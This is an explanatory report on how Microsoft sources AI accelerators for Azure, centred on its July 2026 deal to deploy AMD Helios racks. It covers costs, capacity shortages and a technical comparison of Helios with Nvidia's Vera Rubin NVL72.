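# How Microsoft sources its AI accelerators, and its July 2026 deal for AMD Helios racks in Azure

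## Background: AI chips, cloud data centres and Microsoft's demand for them

Microsoft runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud services, which rents out computers in data centres that Microsoft owns or leases. A growing part of that business is running AI models, which need accelerators, chips that specialise in large matrix calculations. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU). Microsoft buys most of its accelerators from Nvidia. Since January 2026 it has also been running a chip of its own design, Maia 200, and on 20 July 2026 it said it would deploy Helios, a cabinet of 72 accelerators from Nvidia's rival AMD. Amazon, Google and Meta, the other companies that operate data centres on this scale (known as hyperscalers), also have to decide how much to buy from Nvidia, how much to buy from others and how much to design themselves.

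### What an accelerator does

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. It processes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To produce the next token, the computer multiplies a numerical representation of the text so far by one matrix of parameters after another, ending with a probability for every possible token. An ordinary processor (CPU) can do this, but slowly. An accelerator is much less flexible than a CPU but has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel.

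Training sets the model's parameters. The machines run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, work backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed, and adjust all the parameters slightly. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, and takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. Training also needs far more memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machines must store the corrections and their running averages as well as the parameters. Inference can use one byte per parameter in the 8-bit number format FP8, or half a byte in the 4-bit format FP4. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster and cheaper to run but less exact.

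A buyer considering a second supplier can split inference between vendors more easily than training. In a training run, thousands of accelerators exchange corrections at every step, so one slow link holds up the rest. For inference, one copy of the model can run on one vendor's machines and another copy on a competitor's, with no traffic between them.

Inference speed often depends more on how fast an accelerator can read its memory than on the arithmetic speed that vendors advertise. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters in FP8 fills 70 gigabytes. The best chips of 2025 can read roughly 8 terabytes a second from memory and perform roughly 5 quadrillion operations a second. To generate one token for one user, such a chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes nearly 9 milliseconds. The multiplication takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99%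 of the time.

The solution is to serve many users together, so that the accelerator reads the parameters once for all of them. On these figures, it would take about 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. But each user also needs a cache of intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far, which takes up the same memory as the parameters. For a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token in FP8, or 16 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the parameters and 13 such conversations, far fewer than 300. This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right next to the processor, and why its capacity and speed both matter.

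Larger models do not fit on one accelerator. The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model take 500 gigabytes, even in FP4. Engineers therefore split each matrix across several accelerators. Each accelerator computes its part, and they must then combine their results, typically twice per layer, before the next layer can start. A model with a hundred layers therefore needs two hundred exchanges for every token. The scale-up network consists of links fast enough for these exchanges, which let a group of accelerators act almost as one. The scale-out network joins such groups into a cluster and gives each accelerator perhaps a tenth of the scale-up network's speed, or less.

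### From single chips to whole racks

Until recently, buyers usually bought accelerators in servers of eight. Nvidia or AMD supplied the chips, a firm such as Dell or Supermicro often built the server, and the buyer installed it in its own racks and chose the network. Fast links connected only the eight accelerators within a server, so a model too large for one server had to use the slower network. In 2024 Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72, which extended the fast links to 72 accelerators.

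At these speeds a copper cable can carry a signal only a metre or two, so the 72 accelerators have to sit in one cabinet. Together they draw more than 100 kilowatts and produce too much heat for fans to remove. The cabinet therefore needs liquid cooling, and the building needs pipes and power feeds to support it.

The result is a rack-scale system, in which one vendor designs the accelerators, CPUs and switches and sells them as a single machine. The buyer also takes on the vendor's scale-up switches, cooling requirements and usually its network cards, along with the software layer through which programs use the accelerators (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD). A buyer can't replace some of the Nvidia accelerators in such a rack with AMD's. A second source, meaning another supplier able to do the same job, therefore has to offer a complete rack, and AMD had none before Helios. Helios competes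 with Nvidia's rack of the same generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also holds 72 accelerators.

Buyers compare such machines by performance per dollar, meaning the tokens they get for each dollar of total cost, including hardware, power and operation. In Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella gave a similar measure, "tokens per watt per dollar", as the company's main target (Microsoft, 2026).

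### Whose work the machines do

Azure's accelerators serve three groups of users, and the groups differ in who gets to choose the chip.

Microsoft's own products are one source of demand. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, had 15 million paid seats in January 2026. In its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, and the teams that develop Microsoft's MAI models use the same machines. Microsoft chooses the hardware for all of these, and Copilot users can't tell which chip produced an answer.

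AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic reserve computing capacity in very large blocks, years ahead. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that commercial customers had contracted to pay Microsoft for future services. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, that Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. This averages nearly $7 billion a year.

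These customers make up a smaller share of Microsoft's current revenue than of its order book. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the companies that build the most advanced models. Nadella prefers it that way. He said in October that a few quarters of growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" is "not a business as far as I'm concerned", according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Still, a Goldman Sachs analyst on the same call put OpenAI at 11% of the quarter's revenue, or about $10 billion, so Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for current revenue.

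Everyone else rents from Azure in the ordinary way. Some pay by use for models in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, which had over 120,000 customers in October. They also don't need to care which chip is used. Others rent a particular type of machine and run their own software on it. If that software relies on CUDA, they can't switch to an AMD machine until someone adapts the software.

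In October, Nadella described the whole fleet as "one pool", from which the company allocates capacity according to demand. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had listed the competing claims in January: Azure customers, Microsoft's own AI products, its research teams, and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, relayed a Business Insider report in which Microsoft executives said computing power was so scarce that Copilot got it before Azure customers did.

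The pool makes the AMD deal harder to interpret. If Helios racks take over some Copilot work, the Nvidia racks that did it before become available to customers who insist on Nvidia. AMD's share of the fleet would rise, but Microsoft might not return any Nvidia machines or cancel any orders for them.

### What Microsoft spends, and what is still short

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that a company uses for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Microsoft divides it into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, and long-lived assets, mainly data centres. The figures below come from its earnings calls and cover four of the five quarters to September 2026. The earliest are as reported by the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). The last column is the product of the two before it.

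| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | about $17 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | about two thirds | about $25 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | about $27 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | about $34 billion |

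Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year. The number of chips probably rose by less, because Hood attributed part of the latest spending to higher memory and storage prices. The figures also combine CPUs with GPUs and don't separate vendors, so they don't show Nvidia's or AMD's share.

Microsoft has lowered its capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 twice, but neither reduction suggests weaker demand. The July forecast of about $175 billion was lower than an earlier one because Microsoft now assumes that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15, which moves some leases out of capital expenditure. In October Hood lowered the forecast to about $170 billion. She attributed this to delays in capacity that Microsoft had arranged to get from other companies, some of which will now arrive in the first half of 2027. She forecast more than $50 billion for October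 to December.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can supply to equipment. Microsoft added about a gigawatt between April and June 2026 and nearly as much in the last quarter of 2025, but not all of this capacity was for accelerators. Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts in all, of which only about 2 served AI chips, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report from September 2026. The expansion plan described there and in Holloway's (2026) *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032* would more than triple the total to 38 gigawatts. About a third would then go to AI, roughly six times the present amount. Neither total includes computing power that Microsoft rents from specialist firms such as CoreWeave.

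Capacity was still short in October. Hood said customer demand "continues to exceed available supply", and her forecast of 49% to 50% growth for Azure depended on getting more work out of machines already in place. The shortage has affected customers. Foley (2026), in *Compass Point*, offered Azure users a checklist for the error messages that appear when the cloud cannot allocate the machine they ask for. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that Microsoft went to Amazon's cloud in June for extra GitHub capacity.

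However, Microsoft has been switching off capacity that it rented from Oracle, after declining to renew the contract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a Bloomberg story. This hardly refutes Hood, since a company short of computing power can still turn down a particular lot of it, over price or suitability for instance, but it suggests that Microsoft is not taking whatever it can get.

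The effect of the AMD deal depends on what Microsoft is short of. If it is short of accelerators, Helios racks let it do work that it would otherwise turn away. If it is short of buildings with power and cooling, each Helios rack takes a space that an Nvidia rack could have filled, and AMD gains at Nvidia's expense. The evidence leans towards a shortage of buildings. The Bloomberg report that 李 summarised attributed Microsoft's limits on new cloud subscriptions in parts of the United States and Europe to a lack of data-centre capacity, caused partly by the company's decision in early 2025 to pause some projects for fear of overbuilding. Hood also said in July that CPUs and GPUs have relatively short lead times. But the rising price of memory, which every accelerator needs, is a reason not to assume that chips are plentiful.

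### Three sources of accelerators

Nvidia supplies the largest share of Microsoft's AI accelerators, and by late October Microsoft had received its first Vera Rubin GPUs. Azure already uses AMD accelerators and will add Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, which has 72 MI455X accelerators in each rack. Microsoft's own inference chip, the Maia 200, was running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's MAI models by July.

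Adding AMD racks may make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia, or it may only add capacity. Because the fleet is growing so fast, a fall in Nvidia's share can mislead. If Microsoft had 100 racks, all from Nvidia, and bought 100 more, ten of them from AMD, Nvidia's share would drop to 95%, but Microsoft would own nearly twice as many Nvidia racks as before. A more demanding test is how much work Microsoft could move to other chips, how soon and at what cost, if Nvidia raised its prices or delivered late.

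## What Microsoft agreed to deploy in July 2026

AMD and Microsoft announced the deal on 20 July 2026, AMD in a press release and Microsoft in a blog post by Scott Guthrie, who is responsible for its cloud computing products. AMD (2026) called it an expansion of an existing partnership. Azure already rented out an older AMD accelerator, the MI300X, and machines with AMD's CPUs. It will now add Helios racks, two new types of machine that have AMD CPUs but no accelerators, and more of AMD's Pensando network processors. Of these additions, only the Helios racks can take over work that Microsoft would otherwise give to Nvidia's GPUs, so they matter most for its dependence on Nvidia.

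### Helios racks for inference

Microsoft will use the Helios racks for its own services and also rent them to customers as ND MI455X v7 virtual machines. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that Azure presents to the customer as a separate one. In the July post, Microsoft offered these machines for "reasoning, search and agentic workloads", meaning models that work through a problem in many steps, look things up or carry out tasks by themselves. Guthrie gave detailed specifications for the two CPU machines but not for the ND MI455X v7, so customers didn't learn how many of a rack's 72 accelerators a virtual machine would include or what an hour would cost.

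AMD said the users would be Microsoft itself, its AI customers and Azure's AI services. Customers who rent an ND MI455X v7 machine directly will need software that runs on ROCm. Companies that don't want to manage that software themselves can use Foundry Managed Compute, where the customer chooses an open model and Microsoft maintains the software that runs it. Microsoft already offers the MI300X this way and charges by the GPU-hour.

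AMD sells Helios for both training and inference, but it said in the release that the Azure deployment "will use Helios for inference workloads". AMD also wrote that builders of the most advanced models can use its hardware on Azure to "train and serve" them, and Nadella mentioned training in his statement. Both remarks are about AMD's whole range on Azure, which includes the MI300X, so they don't contradict the narrower plan for Helios.

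Using the racks for inference is therefore Microsoft's choice, not a limit of the hardware. According to *From Silicon to Service* (Bhamare and Daly, 2026), Microsoft's engineers run training jobs on Helios as part of their tests. The choice makes sense for a first large deployment, because inference is easier than training to split between vendors. But the deal doesn't directly change which machines Microsoft uses for training. At most, Helios could take over some inference from Nvidia racks and free those racks to train models.

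### The CPU machines

Accelerators sit idle if CPUs can't prepare data for them fast enough. Azure HDv2 is a large CPU machine for supporting work such as cleaning training data, running searches and coordinating AI agents. It uses Venice, the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. In July, Microsoft listed nearly 500 processor cores, 4 terabytes of memory, 32 terabytes of local storage and a 400-gigabit network connection. By 12 November, Microsoft (2026) had changed the core count to more than 500 and the memory to 3.8 terabytes.

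Microsoft also published a test result in November. A preproduction system with two Venice processors prepared a 1.3-terabyte dataset for AI training in about 37 minutes, compared with about 73 minutes for the next-best configuration that Microsoft tested. Microsoft projects the same 49% reduction in time for HDv2. This is the vendor's own benchmark on one data-preparation task, and a whole training run would speed up by much less unless data preparation was the bottleneck.

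The other CPU machine, Azure HXv2, is mainly for companies that design chips. They simulate a circuit many times before manufacturing it, and these simulations benefit from fast cores and a lot of cache, a small store of very fast memory inside the processor. HXv2 has 176 cores that run at more than 5 gigahertz, 50% more cache per core than the earlier HX machines, and either nearly 2 or nearly 4 terabytes of memory. AMD is also an Azure customer and rents HX machines to help design its processors and accelerators. HXv2 machines connect to each other through InfiniBand, a type of network supplied mainly by Nvidia, so Nvidia probably earns something even from this part of the deal.

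The CPU machines increase what Microsoft buys from AMD without reducing what it buys from Nvidia, because an HDv2 machine can prepare data equally well for either company's accelerators. Including CPUs in the partnership's total value would therefore overstate how much AI work Microsoft is moving away from Nvidia.

### Pensando and Azure Boost

A cloud data centre does a lot of work that customers never see, such as directing and encrypting network traffic and connecting each virtual machine to its storage. If the main CPUs do this work, Microsoft can't rent out the cores involved. A data processing unit (DPU) is a separate processor that takes over these jobs, and Pensando is AMD's line of DPUs. Azure Boost is Microsoft's own system for moving such jobs off the CPU.

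AMD said that Azure will use Pensando DPUs in the network linking AMD accelerators and in some other Azure services, and that the two companies are integrating AMD's chips with Azure Boost "across the fleet". In *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, Morgan (2026) says he believes Microsoft has been perhaps the biggest user of Pensando DPUs so far. He adds that Microsoft introduced its own DPU for Azure Boost in November 2024 and now seems to be rewriting the Azure Boost software to run on Pensando.

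If Morgan is right, Microsoft is giving AMD a job that it had designed its own chip to do, while doing the opposite with its Maia accelerators. But AMD wrote only about integration, which could also mean Azure Boost will run on both companies' DPUs. Microsoft is also keeping control of some of the design. According to Bhamare and Daly, it owns the Ethernet network that connects the Helios racks to each other.

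### What "at scale" commits Microsoft to

AMD announced that Microsoft would "ramp AMD Helios at scale". Neither company gave the number of racks, the price, the length of the agreement or any minimum purchase. The Stack asked Microsoft how many racks it was buying, or how much power they would use, but had not received a clear answer when it published *Azure touts trio of new AI instances powered by AMD Helios racks*. AMD did give figures for other buyers: up to 2 gigawatts of its accelerators for Anthropic and 6 gigawatts for Meta.

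"At scale" has no agreed meaning. The announcement would be accurate whether Microsoft bought 500 racks or 5,000, so nobody outside the two companies could show that the deployment had fallen short. AMD's release also includes the usual legal caution that results could differ materially from its expectations, and lists "uncertainties involving the ordering and shipment" of its products among the reasons. Neither company has described a contract or purchase order that commits Microsoft to buying a minimum amount.

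There are still reasons to think that Microsoft has placed firm orders for the first deliveries. Morgan wrote in July that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold every GPU and CPU they could make for the rest of 2026. If so, Microsoft must have reserved its share well before the announcement. It has also assigned engineers to adapt Helios to its data centres, and naming a product after the chip would make it awkward to withdraw quietly. None of this is strong evidence of firm orders for 2027 and later, when most of a large deployment would arrive.

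Neither company announced any exclusivity, and Microsoft remains free to buy from Nvidia. Nadella said on the July earnings call that Azure would be among the first clouds to have both Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin (Digital Citizen, *Microsoft Plans to Deploy Both AMD Helios and NVIDIA Vera Rubin*). AMD also sells Helios to Microsoft's competitors.

AMD has sometimes given buyers an extra incentive by offering warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. Its 2025 deal with OpenAI included warrants for up to 160 million shares, which OpenAI earns in stages as it deploys AMD accelerators. AMD announced those warrants in the same press release as the chips. It mentioned none in the Microsoft release, so a similar grant is unlikely, though confirming that would require checking AMD's securities filings, where the terms of a warrant would normally appear.

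### How large the order might be

There are no official figures for the size of the deal. Morgan said his publication expects it to involve "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and between $5 billion and $10 billion, but he didn't explain how he arrived at those estimates.

Press reports also give a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for one Helios rack. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026), published on the evening of the announcement, appears to be the earliest article to include the price, and it names no source for it. Two days later, *AMD Helios机架级AI系统正式发布* (钟, 2026) repeated the price. That article credits Bloomberg for the Helios specifications, so the price may also come from Bloomberg, but 钟 didn't attribute it separately. Forkast called it an "estimated cost".

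These articles probably all go back to one unknown source, so the repetition doesn't make the figure more reliable. It is also unclear whether the figure is the price a buyer pays or the cost of building a rack, and whether it includes the equipment that connects racks to each other. A company as large as Microsoft would also expect a discount.

If the price is accurate, each accelerator costs between $69,000 and $76,000, including its share of the rack. The table uses the same price to check Morgan's two figures against each other, assuming that "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

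| | At $5.5 million a rack | At $5 million a rack |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion buys | 909 racks, about 65,000 GPUs | 1,000 racks, 72,000 GPUs |
| $10 billion buys | 1,818 racks, about 131,000 GPUs | 2,000 racks, 144,000 GPUs |
| 200,000 GPUs (2,778 racks) cost | about $15.3 billion | about $13.9 billion |

At the lowest press price, even $10 billion would buy well under 200,000 GPUs. For both parts of Morgan's estimate to be right, Microsoft would have to pay between $1.8 million and $3.6 million per rack, or $25,000 to $50,000 per GPU. The upper end is 28% below the lowest press price, a believable discount for a very large customer, but the lower end is about two thirds below it, which is much harder to believe. Morgan may instead have counted only the accelerators and left out the CPUs, the switches and the rack itself.

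Nobody has published the basis for either figure, so it isn't possible to tell which is wrong. The order could be anywhere from about 65,000 GPUs to a few hundred thousand. The dollar estimate seems safer for comparisons, if only because Morgan stated it outright as a range.

If Microsoft receives the Helios racks over a year and keeps buying short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, at the July to September rate of about $34 billion a quarter, Morgan's $5 billion to $10 billion would be 4% to 7% of the total. Even 200,000 GPUs at the full press price would be about 10% or 11%. The share would be smaller if deliveries take longer or Microsoft's spending continues to rise. Morgan's range equals 19% to 37% of the roughly $27 billion of short-lived assets Microsoft bought between April and June 2026, but that comparison overstates the deal's size because Microsoft won't receive all the racks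 in one quarter.

The order could fit into a few weeks of Microsoft's hardware spending, but it is very large for AMD. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data-centre revenue, including all its server CPUs, was a record $8.5 billion from July to September 2026. At Morgan's estimate, the order would be worth between 59% and 118% of that quarter's revenue.

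### From announcement to running racks

In November 2025, AMD aimed to make Helios available in the third quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2025). It denied reports in early 2026 that the racks would be late, and in February The Next Platform reported AMD's assurance that Helios was on track for the second half of the year. This target was looser than the original, since a rack shipped in December would meet it. AMD repeated the second-half target in July, when it said it would begin shipping to customers, including Microsoft.

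ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that Helios was by then going into production. On 3 November AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told financial analysts that the company had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. She said that its lead customers, including Microsoft, had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly", and that customers were running their latest models on them. She expected the number of racks in use to rise substantially in the fourth quarter.

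AMD therefore appears to have met its original target, at least for the first deliveries. But Su's remark about volume referred to the accelerators. For complete racks, she mentioned only customers' first ones and gave no number. Shipping many chips in a quarter doesn't mean that customers have many racks running by the end of it, because someone still has to assemble, install and connect the racks.

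A rack can also be online long before it serves anyone, because Microsoft tests it first, and Bhamare and Daly described that process for Helios. Engineers start by getting each system to boot reliably, detect all its components and report their condition, which often exposes faults in how firmware, drivers and the operating system work together. They then measure one thing at a time, such as memory speed or transfers between two accelerators. An unexpected result may point to a bad driver or a wrong setting, which would be far harder to find during a large job. Finally, they run full training and inference workloads to see how the whole machine behaves under sustained load.

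After the laboratory work, Microsoft does burn-in at the data centre, running heavy workloads for long periods across thousands of GPUs with a fixed, approved combination of hardware and software. This reveals overheating and occasional faults that shorter tests miss, and also tests the network between racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so even 2,000 GPUs would take 28 racks. Microsoft therefore needs far more than its first few deliveries to finish the process.

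Microsoft also tried to shorten the installation stage. It said in November that it and AMD had designed the rack, power supply, cooling and network together, so that Helios would fit into Azure's data centres "without retrofitting". This should save time on each new batch, but it doesn't add space or power, which Microsoft seems to be shortest of.

A notice from AMD suggests that Microsoft was still testing Helios after Su's statement. It said Microsoft was running "workload validation" on Helios to prepare it for inference on Azure. The notice is undated, but AMD's news list places it after the completion of AMD's purchase of the chip designer Taalas, which was still pending on 3 November. Some of Microsoft's racks may have been handling real requests by then, such as those from Copilot users, but neither Su's statement nor the notice establishes this.

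Customers couldn't yet rent ND MI455X v7 in mid-November. In July, Microsoft had given no date for general availability, and its post of 12 November described the MI455X as still "coming to Azure". The AMD accelerator they could rent was still the MI300X, either through Foundry or in virtual machines with eight accelerators each.

The CPU part of the deal has moved faster. In November, Microsoft opened registration for a preview that lets selected customers try HDv2 before its general release. On 20 November, in *Ignite 2026*, Kishan (2026) presented two more families of Azure machines with Venice processors. Su expects cloud providers to offer Venice machines more widely from early 2027.

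## How the Helios rack works and how it compares with Nvidia's

### The MI455X accelerator

A Helios rack has 72 MI455X accelerators, each a package of many pieces of silicon. Eight small chips do the arithmetic. They sit on top of two larger chips that contain a 192-megabyte cache and the wiring between the parts. Two more chips handle traffic in and out of the package, and twelve stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, provide 432 gigabytes. AMD calls this design CDNA 5.

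*AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) lists 256 processing units, each of which can do 65,536 FP4 operations per clock cycle, at up to 2.4 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these numbers gives the chip's advertised speed of 40.3 quadrillion operations a second, or 40.3 petaflops. In FP8 the chip does half as many. Real programs don't reach these speeds. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, AMD measured about 20 petaflops in FP4, half the theoretical peak, even with the matrix size that suits the chip best.

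The biggest difference between the MI455X and Rubin, the accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, is memory. Rubin has only eight memory stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total, and Nvidia tried to make up for this by running each stack faster. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) calculates that each memory connection carries 7.6 gigabits a second on the MI455X and would have to carry 10.7 on Rubin to reach the 22 terabytes a second that Nvidia originally advertised. Memory makers struggled with that speed, and early Rubin chips would get closer to 20 terabytes a second, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Shan and colleagues thought in July that the suppliers had solved the problem, but Nvidia's current specifications list 19.2. The MI455X reads its memory at 23.3 terabytes a second, which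 is 6% faster than Nvidia's original figure for Rubin and 21% faster than the current one.

AMD originally targeted 19.6 terabytes a second, so older articles give a lower figure for Helios. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) calls the increase the biggest difference between the rack AMD first planned and the one it ships.

Not every Helios rack will have the larger memory. In November AMD added the MI450X, which has the same arithmetic speed as the MI455X but 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 432. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that it also has the same memory bandwidth, 23.3 terabytes a second, from eight stacks instead of twelve. That would require 11.4 gigabits a second per connection, faster than the speed Nvidia's suppliers had trouble with, so the figure may be too high. Microsoft has named its Azure machines after the MI455X,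 the chip with the larger memory.

### Trays, cooling and floor space

AMD puts four MI455X accelerators and one Venice CPU on each of 18 compute trays. Nine trays sit above a group of six switch trays and nine sit below it, which keeps the copper cables short. Together the 72 accelerators have 31.1 terabytes of memory and a peak FP4 performance of 2.9 exaflops.

The rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload. About 385 litres of coolant flow through it each minute, and AMD's engineers say this removes roughly 89% of the heat. If the coolant absorbs heat as water does, it warms by about 8°C. The other 11% of the heat goes into the room. At full load that is 25 to 27 kilowatts per rack, so a building for Helios needs strong air cooling as well as liquid cooling.

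Helios uses Open Rack Wide, a format that AMD and Meta developed through the Open Compute Project, where data-centre operators share hardware designs. The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep, about twice the width of Nvidia's. At more than 200 kilowatts per cabinet, a building is likely to run out of power or cooling before it runs out of floor space, so the extra width should matter little even to a company short of data centres.

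All these figures describe AMD's reference design, which buyers can change. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's order is for a version with half the compute chips and half the memory stacks. Microsoft can also choose a different Venice CPU, more ordinary memory or fewer network cards.

### The network inside the rack

Any accelerator in the rack can directly read and write the memory of any other. AMD uses UALink for this, a protocol it launched with other companies in 2024 as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. In Helios, UALink messages travel over Ethernet, the usual networking technology in data centres. AMD calls the combination UALink over Ethernet (UALoE).

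Accelerator A can read a result from accelerator B's memory without involving the CPUs. A's hardware writes a UALink read request, wraps it in an Ethernet frame addressed to B, and sends it to a switch. The switch looks up B in a fixed table and forwards the frame through the right port. If traffic for B is building up, the switch signals senders to pause so that it doesn't have to drop frames. B unwraps the request, reads its memory and returns the data in the same way.

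Each accelerator has 36 links, three to each of the rack's 12 switches, so any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch. Each link carries 400 gigabits a second in each direction, so the 36 links together carry 14.4 terabits, or 1.8 terabytes, a second each way. AMD counts both directions, which gives 3.6 terabytes a second per accelerator and about 260 terabytes a second for the whole rack.

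Microsoft's first Helios racks almost certainly use UALink over Ethernet, although this is an inference from AMD's standard design and the supply of switches. According to StorageReview, Helios links carry UALink's memory commands over ESUN, an Ethernet-based standard that Microsoft supports. ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026), a Russian summary of AMD's launch post, also describes the switches as standard ESUN chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026), the first Helios systems all work this way, probably because native UALink switches weren't ready. Early reports were less clear about which protocol Microsoft would use. Morgan wrote in July that it might begin with ESUN and move to UALink later, but Helios uses the two together.

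Tom's Hardware also warned that Ethernet could add delay and overhead because it wasn't designed to link accelerators this closely. How much this matters depends on the workload, as the example below shows.

### The network between racks

For traffic between racks, AMD attaches Pensando Vulcano network cards directly to each accelerator. A card splits the outgoing data into packets and spreads them over the available routes through the data centre's Ethernet switches, avoiding congestion. Because the packets take different routes, they can arrive out of order. The receiving card writes each one straight into its place in the accelerator's memory and requests only the missing ones again. If a cable breaks, the transfer therefore continues at a lower speed.

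Each Vulcano card carries 800 gigabits a second. With three per accelerator, the rack reaches the 43 terabytes a second that AMD advertises, counting both directions. Nvidia's rack has the equivalent of two per accelerator, so AMD claims a 50% lead. But Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install only two cards per accelerator, which would remove the lead. In AMD's simulations of training on 8,000 GPUs, the third card shortened the job by about 13%. Microsoft plans to use Helios for inference and can fit most models in one rack, so it has less reason to pay for the third card.

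Nvidia's rack has a faster connection between CPU and accelerator. This matters when the caches for conversations no longer fit in HBM and the operator moves some of them to the CPU's memory. Counting both directions, Nvidia's link carries 1.8 terabytes a second, shared by two accelerators, while each MI455X has 256 gigabytes a second to itself. Bringing back a 16-gigabyte cache would take at least 125 milliseconds on Helios and as little as about 18 milliseconds on Nvidia's rack.

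### The two racks on paper

Nvidia has lowered some of its specifications since AMD and most reviewers compared the two racks, so the table gives both the earlier figures, which StorageReview used in July, and the current ones.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72, earlier | Vera Rubin NVL72, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,680 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
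| FP4 speed | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| FP8 speed | 1,450 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Power | 225–245 kW | – | at least about 180 kW at full load (estimate) |

Nvidia also advertises 3,600 petaflops in FP4, which would put it well ahead of Helios. This "sparse" figure assumes that the chip can skip part of the work because some of the numbers are zero. AMD's 2,900 petaflops is a dense figure, which doesn't assume this. TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* noted that AMD claims a 15% lead per GPU while Nvidia leads on published rack figures. Both racks have the same number of GPUs, so the contradiction comes from mixing sparse and dense figures. On dense figures, Helios is 15% ahead both per GPU and per rack.

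Even the dense FP4 figures aren't quite comparable. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so both companies' formats store an extra scale factor for each small block of numbers. Nvidia's format has one for every 16 numbers, while the standard format AMD uses for its headline figure has one for every 32, so Nvidia's is more accurate. Shan and colleagues found code from AMD showing that the MI455X can also run Nvidia's format, so buyers could test both racks at the same accuracy.

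Nvidia's specifications give no power figure for the rack, but they say a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for a rack of 72, including their share of the site's other equipment. A rack probably needs more at full load, because each GPU can draw 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. At that draw, the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs alone would use about 182 kilowatts, so the 40,000-GPU site would have to run its GPUs below their maximum.

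If so, Helios uses at most 24% to 35% more power than Nvidia's rack. The true difference is smaller because the estimate leaves out Nvidia's switches and pumps. For a buyer short of electricity, as Microsoft seems to be, the extra power use could still cancel AMD's lead of 15% in arithmetic and 20% in memory bandwidth, but not its 50% lead in memory capacity.

### Running a trillion-parameter model

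A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes in FP4, not counting the scale factors, which add 6% to 12%. One MI455X holds 432 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two. As in the background section, suppose each user has a 100,000-token conversation whose cache takes 16 gigabytes, though many newer models need less for the cache.

If each pair of MI455X accelerators holds its own copy of the model, each pair has 364 gigabytes left for caches. That is enough for 22 conversations per pair, or 792 across the rack. If all 72 accelerators share one copy, 30.6 terabytes remain, enough for 1,912 conversations. The fast network inside the rack therefore more than doubles the number of conversations by letting the accelerators share one copy of the parameters instead of storing 36. A Vera Rubin rack with one shared copy has room for 1,264 conversations.

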